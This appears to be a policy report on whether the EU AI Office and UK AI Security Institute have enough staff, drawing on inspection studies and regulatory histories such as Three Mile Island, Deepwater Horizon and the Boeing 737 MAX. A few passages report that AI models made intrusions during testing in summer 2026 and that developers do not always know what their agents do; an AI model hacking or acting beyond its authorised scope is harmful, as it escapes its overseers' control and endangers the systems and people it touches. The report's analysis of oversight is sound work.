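The UK institute grew to about 250 people in roughly two years, while the AI Office had 145 after about the same time. The government set up the institute to avoid many of the usual civil service procedures, which its chair, Ian Hogarth, compared to creating start-ups within government. The institute can pay more than ordinary civil service jobs do and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles.

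| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Fixed scales with little flexibility | Above typical civil service pay |
| Nationality | EU citizens only | Nearly all nationalities for many technical roles |
| Hiring procedure | Commission procedures, taking several months | Free of many civil service procedures |
| Funding reported in 2025 | €46.5 million ($55 million) | £100 million ($135 million) at launch |
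| Main work | Applying and enforcing a law | Research and testing |

It is hard to tell which of these differences mattered most, because the institute had all of them at once. Its early success in hiring may also have helped it recruit more people. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and well-known researchers attract others. Many specialists may also prefer research to reading compliance documents or preparing a legal case, whatever the pay.

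The EU could copy some of these advantages more easily than others. Changing the pay scales or citizenship rule for one office would probably meet resistance from other parts of the Commission and national governments. Faster decisions on applications would be less controversial and help keep candidates who already want the job. The EU could also hire outside experts for individual evaluations while posts are vacant.

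Even with the UK's exemptions, the institute competes with AI companies that can pay far more. It also has no legal powers, so its staff have to persuade developers to let them test models.

### What headcounts leave out

An oversight body can't test a model without access to it. In spring 2026, before the AI Office's powers took effect, EU officials wanted to examine Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its new model, while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same for Mythos. Doubling the safety unit's staff at that point would not have let it test Mythos any sooner.

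The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that during talks with OpenAI, the Commission had also not decided who within the EU would receive access. The candidates included the AI Office, the Commission department it belongs to, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Anthropic later offered ENISA access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe. If one body has access and another has the legal power to act on the results, they need a way to share confidential information quickly.

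Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand access, but it still depends on developers to tell it about incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their summer incidents before announcing them, according to officials quoted in a report published by Euronext. But Virkkunen said in November that the Commission had no overall picture and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, and that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. Hiring more people to read reports would not solve this if developers fail to detect the incidents.

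In a November 2026 open letter, three organisations and several researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about compute use and models' test performance. The most demanding duties currently rely on what developers declare about themselves. Verification would require access as well as more staff, because running tests takes much longer than judging evidence others have collected.

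The law can also limit what staff achieve. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and the summer's intrusions happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the intrusions. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. KultureGeek similarly points to the duty under Article 55 to assess and reduce risks from a model's development. If the courts reject this reading, the Commission would be unable to fine anyone for the intrusions, even if additional investigators established exactly what happened.

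Political leaders also influence whether officials use their powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement and that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. President Trump has accused the EU of "robbing" American companies through its digital rules, so a large fine could have consequences well beyond the AI Office. The same team could therefore bring several cases a year or none, depending on its political leaders.

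The office has so few people that its choice of priorities matters a great deal. Touzet wants it to concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models, beginning with risks such as hacking. The EU's systemic-risk rules may cover up to 15 companies, which would give the safety unit between two and three people for each. If the unit concentrated on five, it would have seven or eight people for each, but the other ten companies would receive little attention unless something went wrong.

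## Experiments on whether more inspection reduces harm

Filling the AI Office's empty posts is worthwhile only if the extra staff make AI development safer. AI oversight is too new to show whether they would, but economists have studied the same question for inspectors of workplaces, factories and banks.

Measuring the effect of inspections on harm is difficult because regulators usually send inspectors where they expect trouble. Firms with many inspections therefore tend to have many accidents, and a simple comparison could make it look as if the inspections caused them. Researchers avoid this problem by finding or creating changes in inspection that are unrelated to how dangerous each firm is, for instance by choosing at random which firms to inspect.

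### Random inspections of workplaces and factories

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that safety inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that they had not picked. Levine (2012) told the US Congress that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers detected no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firms' survival.

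Inspectors could have visited any workplace in either group, so the 9 per cent measures the effect of an actual visit. It excludes any precautions that firms take because they might be inspected.

A larger experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India, had a much weaker result. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 481 highly polluting plants received the extra inspections and 479 served as a comparison. Each plant in the first group was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. These plants complied with pollution limits only slightly more often than the others.

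Duflo and colleagues blame poor targeting. Officials normally choose which plants to visit, but the experiment assigned the extra visits at random, and those visits found fewer of the worst polluters. The researchers then used the results to fit a model of how officials choose plants. They estimated that inspections of plants chosen by officials reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections, even though officials had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

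### Changing how auditors are paid

Some plants in Gujarat must also hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different way of hiring these auditors at the same time as the inspection experiment.

Under the ordinary system, each plant chose its own auditor and paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480). Proper measurements at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements and made up the numbers. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit for soot and dust from boilers. When independent engineers repeated the measurements, 59 per cent of the readings were above the limit.

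The experiment covered 473 plants. In about half of them, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

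Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at plants under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from differences between firms.

The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary between plants. For organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30 and an average of 191. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

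The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were mostly the dirtiest ones. These had the most to fear, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the study. This pattern also helps explain why the extra random inspections achieved so little, since a plant found slightly over the limit had much less reason to change than one far above it.

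Duflo and colleagues could not establish how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so the bonus itself was not randomised. The researchers also expected the changes to depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business.

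The regulator later issued new guidelines based on the findings, according to the International Growth Centre's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*.

### What happened when supervisors left

Randomised trials can add inspectors, but few regulators would agree to one that removed nearly all of them. An office move in the US had that effect by accident. In September 1983, the body that supervised thrifts (savings and loan associations, which specialised in home mortgages) in Texas, Arkansas and three neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they had to oversee almost 500 thrifts. Later in the decade, a supervisor would normally oversee no more than three thrifts.

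Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, used the move to study what lenders do when supervision largely stops. An earlier draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018), compares about 170 federally chartered thrifts in the district, which had few supervisors, with thrifts elsewhere that followed the same rules. Congress had recently allowed thrifts to make riskier property loans. By the end of 1985, the share of assets in risky property investments had risen about 7 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere. Thrifts in the district also grew 15 to 21 per cent more than others and used accounting devices to make their finances look stronger.

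The local economy is an unlikely explanation. Commercial banks in the same states, which had different supervisors, took no extra risk. Oil prices were falling at the time, but Kandrac and Schlusche also found the pattern when they compared thrifts in Arkansas with those in neighbouring Missouri, and neither state depended much on oil.

Early in 1986, the other districts sent 250 supervisors and examiners to the area for six weeks. The extra risk-taking stopped, but the thrifts already had the risky loans on their books. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse in supervision led to about 24 additional failures by 1990, costing the government's deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. By a rough calculation, that is almost $150 million for each person who resigned.

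The district's examiners checked the accounts against the rules, while its supervisors could judge whether loans were sound and press a thrift's directors to change course. Examinations per thrift fell by only 28 per cent, so a regulator that counted examinations would have badly underestimated how much oversight had weakened.

### Supervising larger banks

The US Federal Reserve records how many hours its staff spend supervising each bank. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) used these records in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* to estimate the effect of an extra hour of supervision.

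The researchers needed changes in supervisory hours that a bank's own condition had not caused, and they used three. First, a bank gets less attention when other banks in its district need more. Second, some banks have a full examination only every second year, so their hours rise and fall on a fixed schedule. Third, *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) found that the largest banks in each district get extra attention even when banks of the same size elsewhere do not.

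All three gave similar results. According to the 2021 draft by Eisenbach and colleagues, about 5.3 per cent of banks fail or receive a failing rating in a year. Doubling the supervisory hours at a bank reduces this probability by 2.3 percentage points the next year, or by 8 points if the bank already has one of the two worst ratings.

Larger banks take more work to supervise, but less than their size would suggest. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that supervising a bank 10 per cent larger to the same effect takes only about 6 per cent more resources. This corresponds to a simple formula:

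*hours needed = constant × size^0.6*

To achieve the same reduction in risk, a bank ten times as large would need about four times the supervisory hours, whereas ten banks of the original size would need ten times. In practice, supervisors spend hours in direct proportion to a bank's size because a large bank's failure would do more damage.

After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half and roughly halved the share of hours spent on smaller banks. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the shift in hours made large banks safer but raised the risk at small ones by more, so the average bank became more likely to get into trouble. The shift may still have been sensible, because trouble at one giant bank can damage the whole economy. They also estimate that if the Federal Reserve had had its 2014 staff in 2007, about 10 per cent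 fewer banks would have got into trouble during the crisis and its immediate aftermath.

### Why the results differ

The effect of an inspection depends on where inspectors go, what they can find out and what happens afterwards. As a simplified formula:

*problems fixed per inspection = chance that the firm has a serious problem × chance that inspectors find it × chance that the firm then fixes it*

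Suppose officials choose 100 firms to inspect and 30 have serious problems. If inspectors find 80 per cent of the problems and firms fix half of those, the inspections lead to 12 fixes. If the officials had chosen at random, perhaps only 10 of the firms would have had serious problems, and the same work would have led to 4 fixes. The three-to-one ratio matches the estimate from Gujarat, but the other numbers are invented.

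The example also shows why returns diminish. Officials who have a good idea of where the problems are will inspect the firms they most suspect first, leaving less suspect ones for a second team. If the second 100 inspections are no better than random, doubling the number of inspections raises the number of problems fixed from 12 to 16. If firms instead fixed three-quarters of the problems discovered, rather than half, the number would rise from 12 to 18 without any extra inspections.

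The random inspections in Gujarat had a low chance of finding a serious problem, while the auditor reform made the regulator much more likely to hear about one. Both experiments involved the same regulator with the same powers to punish polluters, so the difference in average pollution is good evidence that better information can reduce pollution more than additional visits.

The formula leaves out deterrence, which is probably the main reason why the loss of supervisors had such a large effect. Thrifts changed their behaviour because they no longer expected anyone to object. The studies also begin from very different levels of oversight:

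| Study | Oversight at the start | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Inspectors could visit any of the workplaces | A random visit | 9% fewer injuries |
| Duflo and colleagues, inspections | Officials already visited the plants they suspected | Twice as many visits, with the extra ones at random | Slightly better compliance |
| Duflo and colleagues, auditors | Auditors often reported false readings | New pay, assignment and rechecks | 80% fewer false reports, lower average pollution |
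| Kandrac and Schlusche | 48 people supervised the district | Nearly all field supervisors left | Risky investments up by about 7 points |
| Eisenbach and colleagues | Even the safest banks received some attention | Twice the hours at a bank | Severe trouble down by 2.3 points |

Doubling inspection work had little effect at the Gujarat plants but a large effect at American banks. This may be partly because bank supervisors return to the same firms, know their weaknesses and can order them to change. They can spend an extra hour on a problem they have already noticed, while an extra random visit may go to a plant where there is little to find.

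### How far the results apply to AI

The EU's systemic-risk rules cover so few companies that officials can examine all of them. They still have to decide where to look inside each company, which may have many internal models and test environments. US workplace inspectors can use injury records to decide where to look. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a programme that selects workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. AI regulators have no comparable figure for ranking developers or models, so some of their first recruits should probably work on incident reports, whistleblowers' tips and other ways of finding problems. A few random checks would also help, because officials with poor information can overlook the same problem for years.

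The auditor experiment suggests that a regulator can make private auditors much more honest by repeating only a fifth of their checks. This works best when competent people measuring the same thing get the same answer. Engineers can agree on how much waste is in a water sample, but two teams may reach different conclusions about whether a model could help someone build a weapon because one team is better at questioning it. A disagreement would then be weak evidence that the first team had been dishonest. Gujarat also had 34 to 42 auditing firms to choose from each year, while few organisations can test the most advanced AI models. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries.

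Penalties also differ. Gujarat's plants knew that the regulator could cut off their electricity and that it often punished violations. The AI Office can impose large fines, but its known enforcement work up to December 2026 was mostly requests for information. If developers doubt that it will fine them, extra inspectors will have less effect than they had in Gujarat or at American banks.

Like the thrifts, AI developers are expanding quickly into activities with a short track record. The thrift regulator could recover because eleven other districts had trained staff to lend. AI regulators have no such reserve, since the AI Office's safety unit and the UK institute's technical staff together number only about 130. An AI regulator that lost its experienced staff might take years to replace them, and the harm could appear long after they left.

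Growth in AI could be more manageable if large developers, like large banks, take fewer hours to supervise relative to their size. If the formula for banks applied to AI, the regulator would need about 1.9 times the hours if the industry tripled because existing developers grew, but three times the hours if it tripled because new developers of the same size entered. But bank supervisors have long experience and a standard measure of a bank's size, its assets. Nobody has estimated a similar figure for AI developers, and a larger developer may be harder to supervise because it does things that no other company has tried.

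The evidence on moving bank supervisors suggests that if the AI Office concentrated on the few most capable developers, as some have proposed, risk would probably fall at those companies and rise at the others. That trade-off is easier to accept in banking, where a small bank's failure usually does limited damage. A small AI developer could release a model with dangerous abilities, so regulators would need some way to notice this even if they spent most of their hours on the leading developers.

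Regulators will find it hard to repeat these experiments in AI because serious incidents are rare and there are few companies. Suppose ten developers average one serious incident a year each, and extra inspections at five of them reduce incidents there by 9 per cent, the same as the reduction in injuries in California. Because incidents occur partly by chance, the experiment would have to run for about 370 years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Even if the inspections halved incidents, it would take about nine years.

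A regulator could learn sooner by measuring events that are more common than disasters. Kandrac and Schlusche could see thrifts taking more risk years before many of them failed, and Duflo and colleagues compared auditors' reports with repeat measurements. An AI regulator could record how often repeat tests confirm developers' results, how many security weaknesses inspectors find, and how quickly companies fix them. It could then check some randomly chosen systems more deeply than others and see whether the extra hours uncover more problems.

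## Industries that grew faster than their inspectors

Official inquiries and histories, unlike these studies, cover long enough periods to show an industry outgrowing its regulator. However, they have no comparison group and usually begin after something has gone wrong. Four American cases are well documented. In nuclear power, deepwater drilling and aircraft certification, weak oversight came before a disaster. In generic drugs, reviewers fell years behind, then partly caught up once the industry began paying for more reviewers.

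### Nuclear power before Three Mile Island

American electricity companies began ordering nuclear reactors in large numbers in the mid-1960s. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had to review each design and inspect the construction work. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that the commission's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent between 1965 and 1970, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent. Each case therefore had about a fifth as many staff as before. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months.

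In 1974 Congress broke up the agency and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Very little radioactive material got out.

President Carter's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the NRC was "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not given priority to overall safety. When a safety problem affected many plants, officials labelled it "generic" and could then license each plant without solving it. The list of "safety-related" equipment omitted both the valve that stuck and a second valve on the same pipe, because either one could close the pipe.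 Inspectors did not ordinarily check equipment that was not on the list.

The NRC's main inspector for the reactor had completed an inspection shortly before the accident. He read the company's records and interviewed its staff but did not physically examine any equipment. At the time, inspectors worked from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

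The NRC had also received a warning before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut off emergency cooling during a similar incident. One inspector spent about five months in 1978 trying to get his own office to take the problem seriously. He then went directly to two of the NRC's commissioners, who did not meet him until a week before the accident but agreed that the problem deserved more attention.

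More inspectors would not necessarily have helped the NRC, because it ignored the ones it had. In its findings on the agency, the Kemeny Commission criticized low staffing only once, at a part-time advisory committee. Its last finding was that the NRC could not ensure acceptable safety with its existing "organization, staff, and attitudes". The boom of the 1960s may still have encouraged some of those attitudes, since an agency with far too many cases has good reason to accept a company's paperwork and postpone problems that would hold up every licence. But orders for new reactors had nearly stopped by the time of the accident, so the pressure had probably eased, and the staffing figures end nine years earlier.

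#### The origin of resident inspectors

The best-known reform from this period is the use of resident inspectors, who work permanently at one plant, but the idea predates the Three Mile Island accident. Regulators began a trial in June 1974 with two inspectors based near power plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* reports that the NRC adopted the programme in 1977 and sent 20 inspectors to plants in 1978. The accident sped up the expansion, and by 1981 every operating site had at least one resident inspector.

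The Three Mile Island accident at first slowed the NRC's placement of resident inspectors. The agency planned to have 49 in place by the end of September 1979 but managed only 40, partly because it had diverted staff to the accident. Two months later it had 57 in place and had chosen another 60 to move. Its target for the end of September 1980 was 157 inspectors at 86 sites, nearly four times the 40 inspectors it had a year earlier.

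The programme probably improved inspection, but the evidence is weak. GAO's *Better Inspection Management Would Improve Oversight of Operating Nuclear Plants* (1985) found that many NRC inspectors and utility officials believed inspection had improved since the accident, but both groups had an interest in saying so. It also found that the average inspection time per plant fell in 1983, even though the NRC was requiring more inspections.

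An inspector who spends years at one plant may also become too close to the people who run it. The NRC therefore moved its resident inspectors every five years. By 1997 it was preparing to try seven, because moving people too often wastes what they have learned about a plant (NRC, 1997). AI regulators would face the same trade-off if they assigned officials to individual developers, an idea the next section examines.

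### Deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) oversaw offshore drilling in US waters until 2010. The Interior Department created it in 1982 after a commission found that its predecessor could not collect royalties effectively, according to *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, given to Congress on behalf of a watchdog group. The agency leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the income and enforced the safety rules. Stricter safety rules could therefore reduce the revenue it had been set up to collect.

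Between 1985 and 2009, the number of producing wells in Gulf waters deeper than 1,000 feet rose from 65 to 602, and deepwater oil production grew by 2,000 per cent. In 2010 the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had about 60 inspectors for the whole Gulf, including its shallow waters. The number of inspectors would have had to grow more than ninefold from 1985 to keep up with deepwater wells alone, and it grew far less than that.

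On 20 April 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven crew members died, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, and oil flowed into the Gulf for months. Before the blowout, the crew had done a negative-pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well to see whether oil or gas leaked in, but they misread the result and carried on.

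No federal rule required this test or described how to do it. *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011), a blog post that reproduces the inquiry's main passage on the regulator, adds that there were no detailed rules on testing the well's cement. An inspector on the rig that day would have had no standard to enforce. The MMS had also approved several changes to the well's design, some of which may have made a blowout more likely. Its most important shortage was therefore of engineers who could write rules and question a drilling plan.

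Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) quotes a Commission staff paper in which a federal employee estimated that BP and the wider industry had ten times the government's expertise in containing a deepwater well. Only four or five federal employees in Houston were overseeing BP's work, and one of them missed important engineering meetings despite working 80 hours a week. This was during the effort to contain the well in the months after the explosion, although the article presents it as a lapse before the spill. It is still good evidence of the gap in expertise, which the government had trouble closing because oil companies paid more.

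The Commission blamed the MMS but traced the root of the problem to industry, members of Congress and several administrations, which had resisted or failed to support stricter rules and more money for regulators. The staff shortage was thus partly a result of industry influence, so treating the two as separate causes is misleading.

Reform began with restructuring the agency. The Interior Department abolished the MMS on 18 June 2010, according to its *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*. In January 2011, the Commission's leading recommendation was to create a safety agency completely separate from the officials who lease the seabed, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. The department set one up that October.

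### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

When the FAA certifies an aircraft design, the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking. Under a programme that Congress required, the FAA authorises a company to do some certification work on its behalf. An international panel of regulators that reviewed the 737 MAX in 2019 found that about 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this arrangement, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people, which is more than 30 Boeing employees for each person in that office.

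Such arrangements greatly reduce the number of people the government has to hire. If those 1,500 employees had worked full-time on certification, replacing them with officials would have more than doubled the staff of the FAA's aircraft certification office.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. It was the twelfth version developed from the original 737, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 189 people on Lion Air flight 610 and 157 on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

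Boeing had not classified MCAS as a safety-critical system. Good Morning America reports that the committee's investigators concluded the company had played down how new the software was to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. A larger FAA team might have looked at MCAS anyway, but the documents it worked from would have given it little reason to.

Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that FAA managers also sometimes overruled the agency's own technical specialists. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes the final report as describing "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". But a shortage of officials is not among the five main causes the report identifies, which are production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment,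 conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who represented the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the agency.

The majority party's staff wrote the report, and the FAA disputed some of the criticism. The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, told the committee that the certification system was not broken, though he agreed that it could improve. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told Good Morning America that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe". If an aircraft model can meet every rule and still crash twice in five months, a regulator could check compliance perfectly and miss the danger.

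Growth explains less about the failures of aviation oversight than about those in nuclear power or drilling. Certifying aircraft became harder because software took over more of the flying, and the FAA had already delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. The FAA had struggled to produce a better staffing formula for its safety inspectors, but such a formula would not have made managers listen to their engineers. Congress kept delegation but passed a law in December 2020 that gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees act on its behalf. That law mainly covered design approval, but the panel that blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024 did so because of a manufacturing fault that left its bolts missing.

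### The generic drug backlog

In the US, manufacturers need FDA approval to sell generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of medicines whose patents have expired. Woodcock (2016), who then ran the FDA's drug centre, told the Senate in *Implementation of the Generic Drug User Fee Amendments of 2012 (GDUFA)* that yearly applications rose from 352 in 1990 to 1,103 in 2012 and that staffing did not keep pace. The number of applications waiting for more than 180 days rose from 51 in 2000 to 2,299 in 2012.

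The FDA proposed charging generic drug makers fees in every budget request from fiscal year 2008 onward. The first of those requests would have gone to Congress in early 2007, but Congress did not allow the fees until July 2012. By then the median generic drug review took about 31 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generic Drugs and GDUFA Reauthorization*.

Under the new law, manufacturers agreed to pay about $300 million a year for five years, and the FDA agreed to deadlines. It planned to hire 921 people in three years, as Drug Store News' *GDUFA tackles backlog of drug approval applications, FDA hires more staff* reports, and had hired 1,192 by the end of the third. It also reorganised its generic drug office and replaced its computer systems. The FDA took time to use the money. GAO found that it used $121 million in fees in 2013 and $373 million in 2016, and recommended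 that it plan how to use its unspent fees.

#### Whether the reviewers caught up

By January 2016 the FDA had given a first answer to 84 per cent of the 2,866 applications that were waiting when the programme began. GAO, which had no stake in the programme, confirmed that the agency had surpassed many of its goals. But that same month, *Senate Scrutinizes Generic Drug Approval Backlog* in Pharmacy Times reported that more than 3,800 applications were still waiting and that average approval times had risen from 31 months to 42.

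These figures are compatible because the FDA's first response to an application is often a list of faults. Applications needed about four rounds of review on average, and the FDA approved only 27 in the first round between 2009 and July 2014. *Statement by David Gaugh* made this point for the manufacturers' association, which wanted the FDA to approve applications, not just act on them. The manufacturers were partly responsible, however, because nearly 900 of the applications were back with companies that had yet to correct them.

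Clearing a backlog also makes average approval times look worse for a while. Any application from before October 2012 that the FDA approved in January 2016 had waited at least 40 months, so each such approval raised the average. An AI regulator working through a backlog should report waiting times for new cases separately, or it may appear to be failing just as its new staff begin to help.

The forecasts were poor too. The FDA had planned for 750 applications a year but received 968 in 2013 and 1,473 in 2014, an average of 63 per cent above the plan. In 2015 it received only 545. It coped partly because it had collected fees for reviewing new drugs since 1992, and Woodcock credits that experience for the speed of the expansion.

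#### Fees for AI oversight

Fees could pay for AI oversight at little cost to developers. Seventy-five testers would cost $29 million a year. If the 15 companies that the EU's systemic-risk rules may cover split that equally, each would pay about $1.9 million a year. Anthropic spent more than twice that amount every hour on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

A fee linked to the number of models would also grow with the workload, whereas the AI Office's 38 proposed posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. But the office would still have rigid pay scales and a citizenship rule, so some of the fee money might go unspent, as it did at the FDA.

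Getting the fee adopted would be harder than calculating it. Generic drug makers agreed to pay because every month of delay cost them sales. AI developers in the EU have no such incentive, since a slow regulator does not delay their releases and a faster one might fine them sooner, so lawmakers would probably have to impose the fee. They should also be careful about copying the FDA's deadlines, because a regulator may ask fewer questions in order to finish each case on time.

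### How far too few staff were to blame

The industries grew at very different speeds:

| Industry | Measure of the work | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Licensing and inspection caseload | 1965–1970 | 48% |
| Deepwater drilling | Producing wells | 1985–2009 | 10% |
| Generic drugs | New applications | 1990–2012 | 5% |
| Advanced AI (Kumar and Manning's median forecast) | New models above 10^25 FLOP | 2025–2028 | 30% |

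There is no comparable figure for aircraft certification. The generic drug case shows that a regulator can fall far behind even without fast growth. Work that grows 5 per cent a year triples in about 22 years, and if lawmakers keep the budget roughly flat for that long, a large backlog builds up. The number of AI models is forecast to grow much faster than the number of drug applications or deepwater wells did, so the same neglect would cause a similar gap in a few years.

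All four regulators had too little capacity for the work, but other problems mattered as well:

| | Staff | Rules and powers | Expertise | Mission and industry influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Fell far behind in the 1960s | Made little use of fines | Most inspectors wanted clearer technical guidance | Licensing came first, and a trade group delayed new instruments |
| Deepwater drilling | About 60 inspectors for the Gulf | No rule on the crucial test | Industry was far ahead | Collected revenue from the companies it policed |
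| Boeing 737 MAX | About 45 officials for 1,500 Boeing employees | Rules allowed an unsafe design | Managers overruled specialists | Boeing employees did much of the checking |
| Generic drugs | Main cause of the backlog | Companies could not sell without approval | Some drugs lacked a test method | Industry wanted faster reviews |

If each regulator had had twice as many staff and nothing else had changed, the FDA would have had a much smaller backlog. The NRC might have read its incident reports and connected Davis-Besse with other plants, but only if someone senior had paid attention. The MMS would have inspected more rigs, but against rules that did not cover the fatal mistake. The FAA's extra staff could have been overruled, as its existing staff were. These judgements are hypothetical, but they suggest that staff numbers explain delays better than they explain disasters.

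The cases also suggest that busy regulators put permits and approvals ahead of work that nobody outside the agency is waiting for, such as studying old incidents, rewriting a drilling rule or re-examining a system that the manufacturer calls routine. Companies notice when a permit or approval is late, and they complain to politicians. In nuclear power, licensing displaced the less visible work. In aviation, delegation allowed certification to continue but left officials less familiar with the details.

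Most of the EU's work on AI models is also out of public view. If the AI Office falls behind in reading safety documents, no product launch will be late and the public may never hear about it. The FDA could tell Congress exactly how many applications were overdue, and that kind of evidence eventually led to the generic drug fees. The AI Office could give lawmakers similar evidence by publishing how many documents it has not read and how long they have waited.

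### The limits of case histories

Governments order inquiries after disasters, so these cases are not a fair sample of regulators with too few staff. Suppose 100 industries have outgrown their inspectors, another 100 have enough inspectors, and five industries in each group have a disaster. Staffing makes no difference to the risk in this example, but five of the ten inquiries will still find an overstretched regulator, and many of those five will list understaffing as a cause.

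If only one of the well-staffed industries had suffered a disaster, the industries with too few inspectors would have had five times the risk. The findings of the five inquiries into overstretched regulators could be the same in both situations. Researchers would need to know about the 95 industries that outgrew their inspectors without a disaster to tell the two situations apart, but nobody writes reports about those industries.

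A staff shortage that lasts for decades cannot by itself explain why an accident happened on a particular day, although it may have made one more likely every year. NRC inspectors visited dozens of other nuclear sites as briefly as they visited Three Mile Island, and none of those sites had a similar accident. The MMS also oversaw hundreds of deepwater wells that did not blow out.

The bias can also understate the danger. Inquiries miss harm that builds up slowly, such as illness from pollution that no one measured, and disasters that well-staffed regulators prevented. Generic drugs appear in the record without a disaster only because the FDA counted the applications awaiting review.

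Hindsight also makes the Davis-Besse report seem easier to pick out than it was. In 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island showed its importance, it was one report among many. A larger staff would have read more of them but also had more false alarms to sort through.

Evidence recorded before the outcome is less open to this objection. In 1978, a year before the Three Mile Island accident, GAO criticised the NRC for doing little independent testing and relying heavily on companies' own assessments. The FDA asked for fees year after year while its backlog grew. Such records show that a problem was visible at the time, but they cannot show how much harm it caused. To measure the harm, researchers need a comparison like the one in the savings-bank study, where other districts kept their supervisors.

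If AI regulators published their coverage and the incidents in their jurisdictions every quarter from the start, including in quiet years, researchers could eventually see whether periods of low coverage led to more incidents. The records would also include periods when a regulator fell behind and nothing happened.

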